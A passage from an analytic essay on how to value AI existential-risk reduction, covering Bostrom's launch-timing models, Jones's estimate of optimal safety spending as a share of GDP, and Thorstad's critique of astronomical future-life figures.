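These numbers seem to make speed overwhelmingly urgent. But if the galaxies can support life for a billion years, a year's delay loses only a billionth of the total, while a one-point rise in the risk of extinction loses a hundredth. That single percentage point is therefore worth a delay of

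0.01 × 1 billion = 10 million years.

The number of lives cancels out of this comparison, as V did between projects A and B. By the same arithmetic, bringing AGI forward by a month is worth as much as lowering the risk by one in 12 billion. A project that brings AGI forward by a month but adds more risk than that makes things worse. Bostrom explicitly set aside cases with infinitely many people, so his argument for safety doesn't depend on them.

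The argument depends on counting future people as much as present ones. Bostrom notes that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist regardless, also has a reason to want speed, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### How long to wait if only existing people count

Bostrom returned to this in 2026 with a set of models that count only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and a failed launch kills everyone at once. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy when

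(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

A more realistic choice is when to launch. Let m₀ be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Safety research lowers the risk of failure at a continuous rate *r*. If *p* is the risk at the start, expected remaining life with a launch at time *t* is

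(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by 1,400 years. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best date shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is 0.105 and this threshold is 18.6%. The table gives some of the resulting waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

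| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The formula's results change little when the benefit becomes infinite. If life after a successful launch has no end, m₁ is zero and the threshold rises from 18.6% to 19.2%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait falls from 9.4 years to 9.1. Even an unlimited benefit for each person therefore doesn't justify launching at once, because waiting can also lead to that benefit, with a better chance of success. Bostrom similarly argues that delay is still best in some cases, however good life after AGI would be.

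Counting future generations changes the answer much more. If the starting risk is still 50% and still falls by 10% a year, but individual lifetimes are replaced with a billion-year future for humanity, the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste* implies that people should wait about 170 years, until the risk is around one in 100 million. If humanity also has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from some other cause, the best wait falls to about 38 years, and the risk at launch is just under 1%. Binder (2021) weighed a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

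In his later models, Bostrom adds discounting, better quality of life and risk aversion. He also supposes that safety research would speed up sharply once people had a finished system to study. In one scenario, this research cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for another year and 5% after that. The best pause is then about four months if the risk starts at 5% and 16 months if it starts at 50%. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause before deploying it fully. This advice depends on the early burst of safety progress, for which he has no measurements.

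On the forum LessWrong, some readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that existing people care about the future of humanity as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim the narrower view is correct, only that it is worth knowing what follows from it. Others pointed out that the models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and treat advances in ordinary medicine as a side case. Bostrom agreed that progress on ageing would make a longer wait better. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's position accelerationist and finds it abhorrent. The paper doesn't claim to support any particular policy, and it lists many ways in which a badly designed pause could backfire. Omitting fates worse than death is the most serious problem for the estimates, since including them would lower every estimate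 of acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on making AI safe

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming and asks what share of GDP to spend on reducing that risk. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations.

At the usual US figure of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If spending could remove the entire risk, it would be worth up to 12% of GDP a year for ten years. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

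In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that it is best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the draws and at least 1% in 65% of them.

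These shares look too high by Jones's own figures. He values the removal of all the avoidable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, yet 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The formula in this version, from March 2025, seems to set the benefit of ten years' spending against the loss of one year's consumption. If the cost counts in all ten years, spending is worthwhile only when

0.69 × (value of removing all the avoidable risk, in years of GDP) > 1

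The 0.69 is the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove if every dollar were as effective as the first. In the baseline, the left side is 0.69 × 0.6, or 0.42, so the best amount to spend is zero.

The answer changes if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. At 1%, it gives about 3% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present population. Large spending can therefore be justified without counting future generations, but under Jones's other assumptions, only if the risk is above about 2.4%.

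Jones's baseline also implies that, with a US GDP of about $29 trillion, the first million dollars spent on safety would lower the risk by roughly 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, slightly more than project B would. Counting everyone alive in the world, that is about $1 million per expected life saved. This is well below the standard of $10 million a life, but 200 to 300 times as expensive as GiveWell's charities. The estimate is illustrative, because Jones had no data on how much risk safety work removes and assumed a plausible value for the effectiveness of spending.

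### How many future lives are at stake

Published estimates of the number of future lives differ enormously. Jones mentions writers who stress the trillions of people who may live in the future. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that our supercluster could support 10²³ biological people or 10³⁸ simulated ones at a time. He also cites Milan Ćirković's estimate that each century of delay loses at least 10⁴⁶ lives. Bostrom's 2013 figure, which Bouchard's parody used, was 10⁵². Project A costs $1,000 per life if a trillion lives are at stake, but 10⁻³⁷ dollars per life if 10⁵² are.

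Most of these figures describe how many lives the available resources could support, not how many lives to expect. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) and later work that estimates based on these figures greatly overstate the value of reducing extinction risk. One reason is that humanity would also have to survive every later century to reach those figures.

Suppose the risk of extinction is *q* in every century, and each century contains *v* lives. If people get through this century, they can expect 1/*q* more, so the number of lives at stake now is *v*/*q*. Removing this century's risk completely adds *q* to the chance of survival, and is worth

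*q* × *v*/*q* = *v*,

or a single century of lives. With ten billion lives a century, the results for project A are:

| Risk in each later century | Expected lives at stake | Cost per expected life, project A |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | $20,000 |
| 10% | 10¹¹ | $10,000 |
| 1% | 10¹² | $1,000 |
| One in 10 million | 10¹⁷ | 1 cent |

At a risk of 10% a century, the health charities beat project A. People who think that humanity is in great and lasting danger therefore have less reason to value a small cut in this century's risk, though many of them assume the opposite. Estimates that multiply today's risk reduction by a billion years of lives rely on assumptions like those in the last row. Even at a risk of one in 10 million per century, humanity has only a 37% chance of lasting a billion years.

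Thorstad also objects that the large figures rest on the assumption that people will multiply until they fill the available space. Population might instead level off or shrink, as it is already doing in some countries. If each century had one billion lives instead of ten billion, every cost in the table would be ten times higher.

The usual reply is that the present danger is temporary. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend what is needed to reduce them. Settlements around distant stars might also be too far apart for one disaster to destroy them all, as in Wilkinson's model. Thorstad doubts that the reasons people give for expecting risk to fall this way are strong enough, since it would have to fall by a factor of around a million and stay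 low for an extremely long time.

A second reply, which requires much less confidence, is that even a 1% chance of the risk falling to one in 10 million puts the expected number of lives at stake at 10¹⁵ or more, so project A costs no more than a dollar a life. The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the 10¹⁵ comes from that 1%. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would get 10¹¹ from the same scenario, and there is very little evidence for choosing between the two probabilities. Thorstad's objection shows that a large V needs a separate argument about survival far beyond this century, though it doesn't show that V is small.

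### Keeping an estimate informative

An analyst can make these assumptions visible by stating the estimate's cap on the value at stake, repeating the calculation with other caps, and reporting the grant's effect separately. A reader who rejects the figure of 10⁵² future lives can then substitute another. The cap should not apply to the grant's effect, which needs its own range.

The estimate should also include the chance that the grant does harm. A safety project might, for example, give a company false confidence or produce a technique that also makes AI more capable. Suppose project A changes the chance of a good outcome by 10⁻⁹ per million dollars, but the direction is uncertain.

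| Cap on lives at stake | Expected lives saved if A certainly helps | If it has a 60% chance of helping and 40% of harming | If the chances are 45% and 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 10¹² | 1,000 | 200 | −100 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 2 million | −1 million |

If A has a 60% chance of helping, its net effect is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, only twice that of a project B that is certain to help. If the chance is 45%, each dollar spent on A does harm on average. Raising the cap increases the size of each result but never changes its sign, so a huge value at stake can't make up for not knowing whether the project helps.

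Even a careful calculation should not be the only basis for a grant. GiveWell (2017) explains that its cost-effectiveness estimates have many limitations, so it also gives significant weight to an organisation's track record and the strength of the evidence for a programme. Such checks are more necessary for an AI project whose benefit depends on a probability of one in a billion, but there are fewer ways to carry them out.
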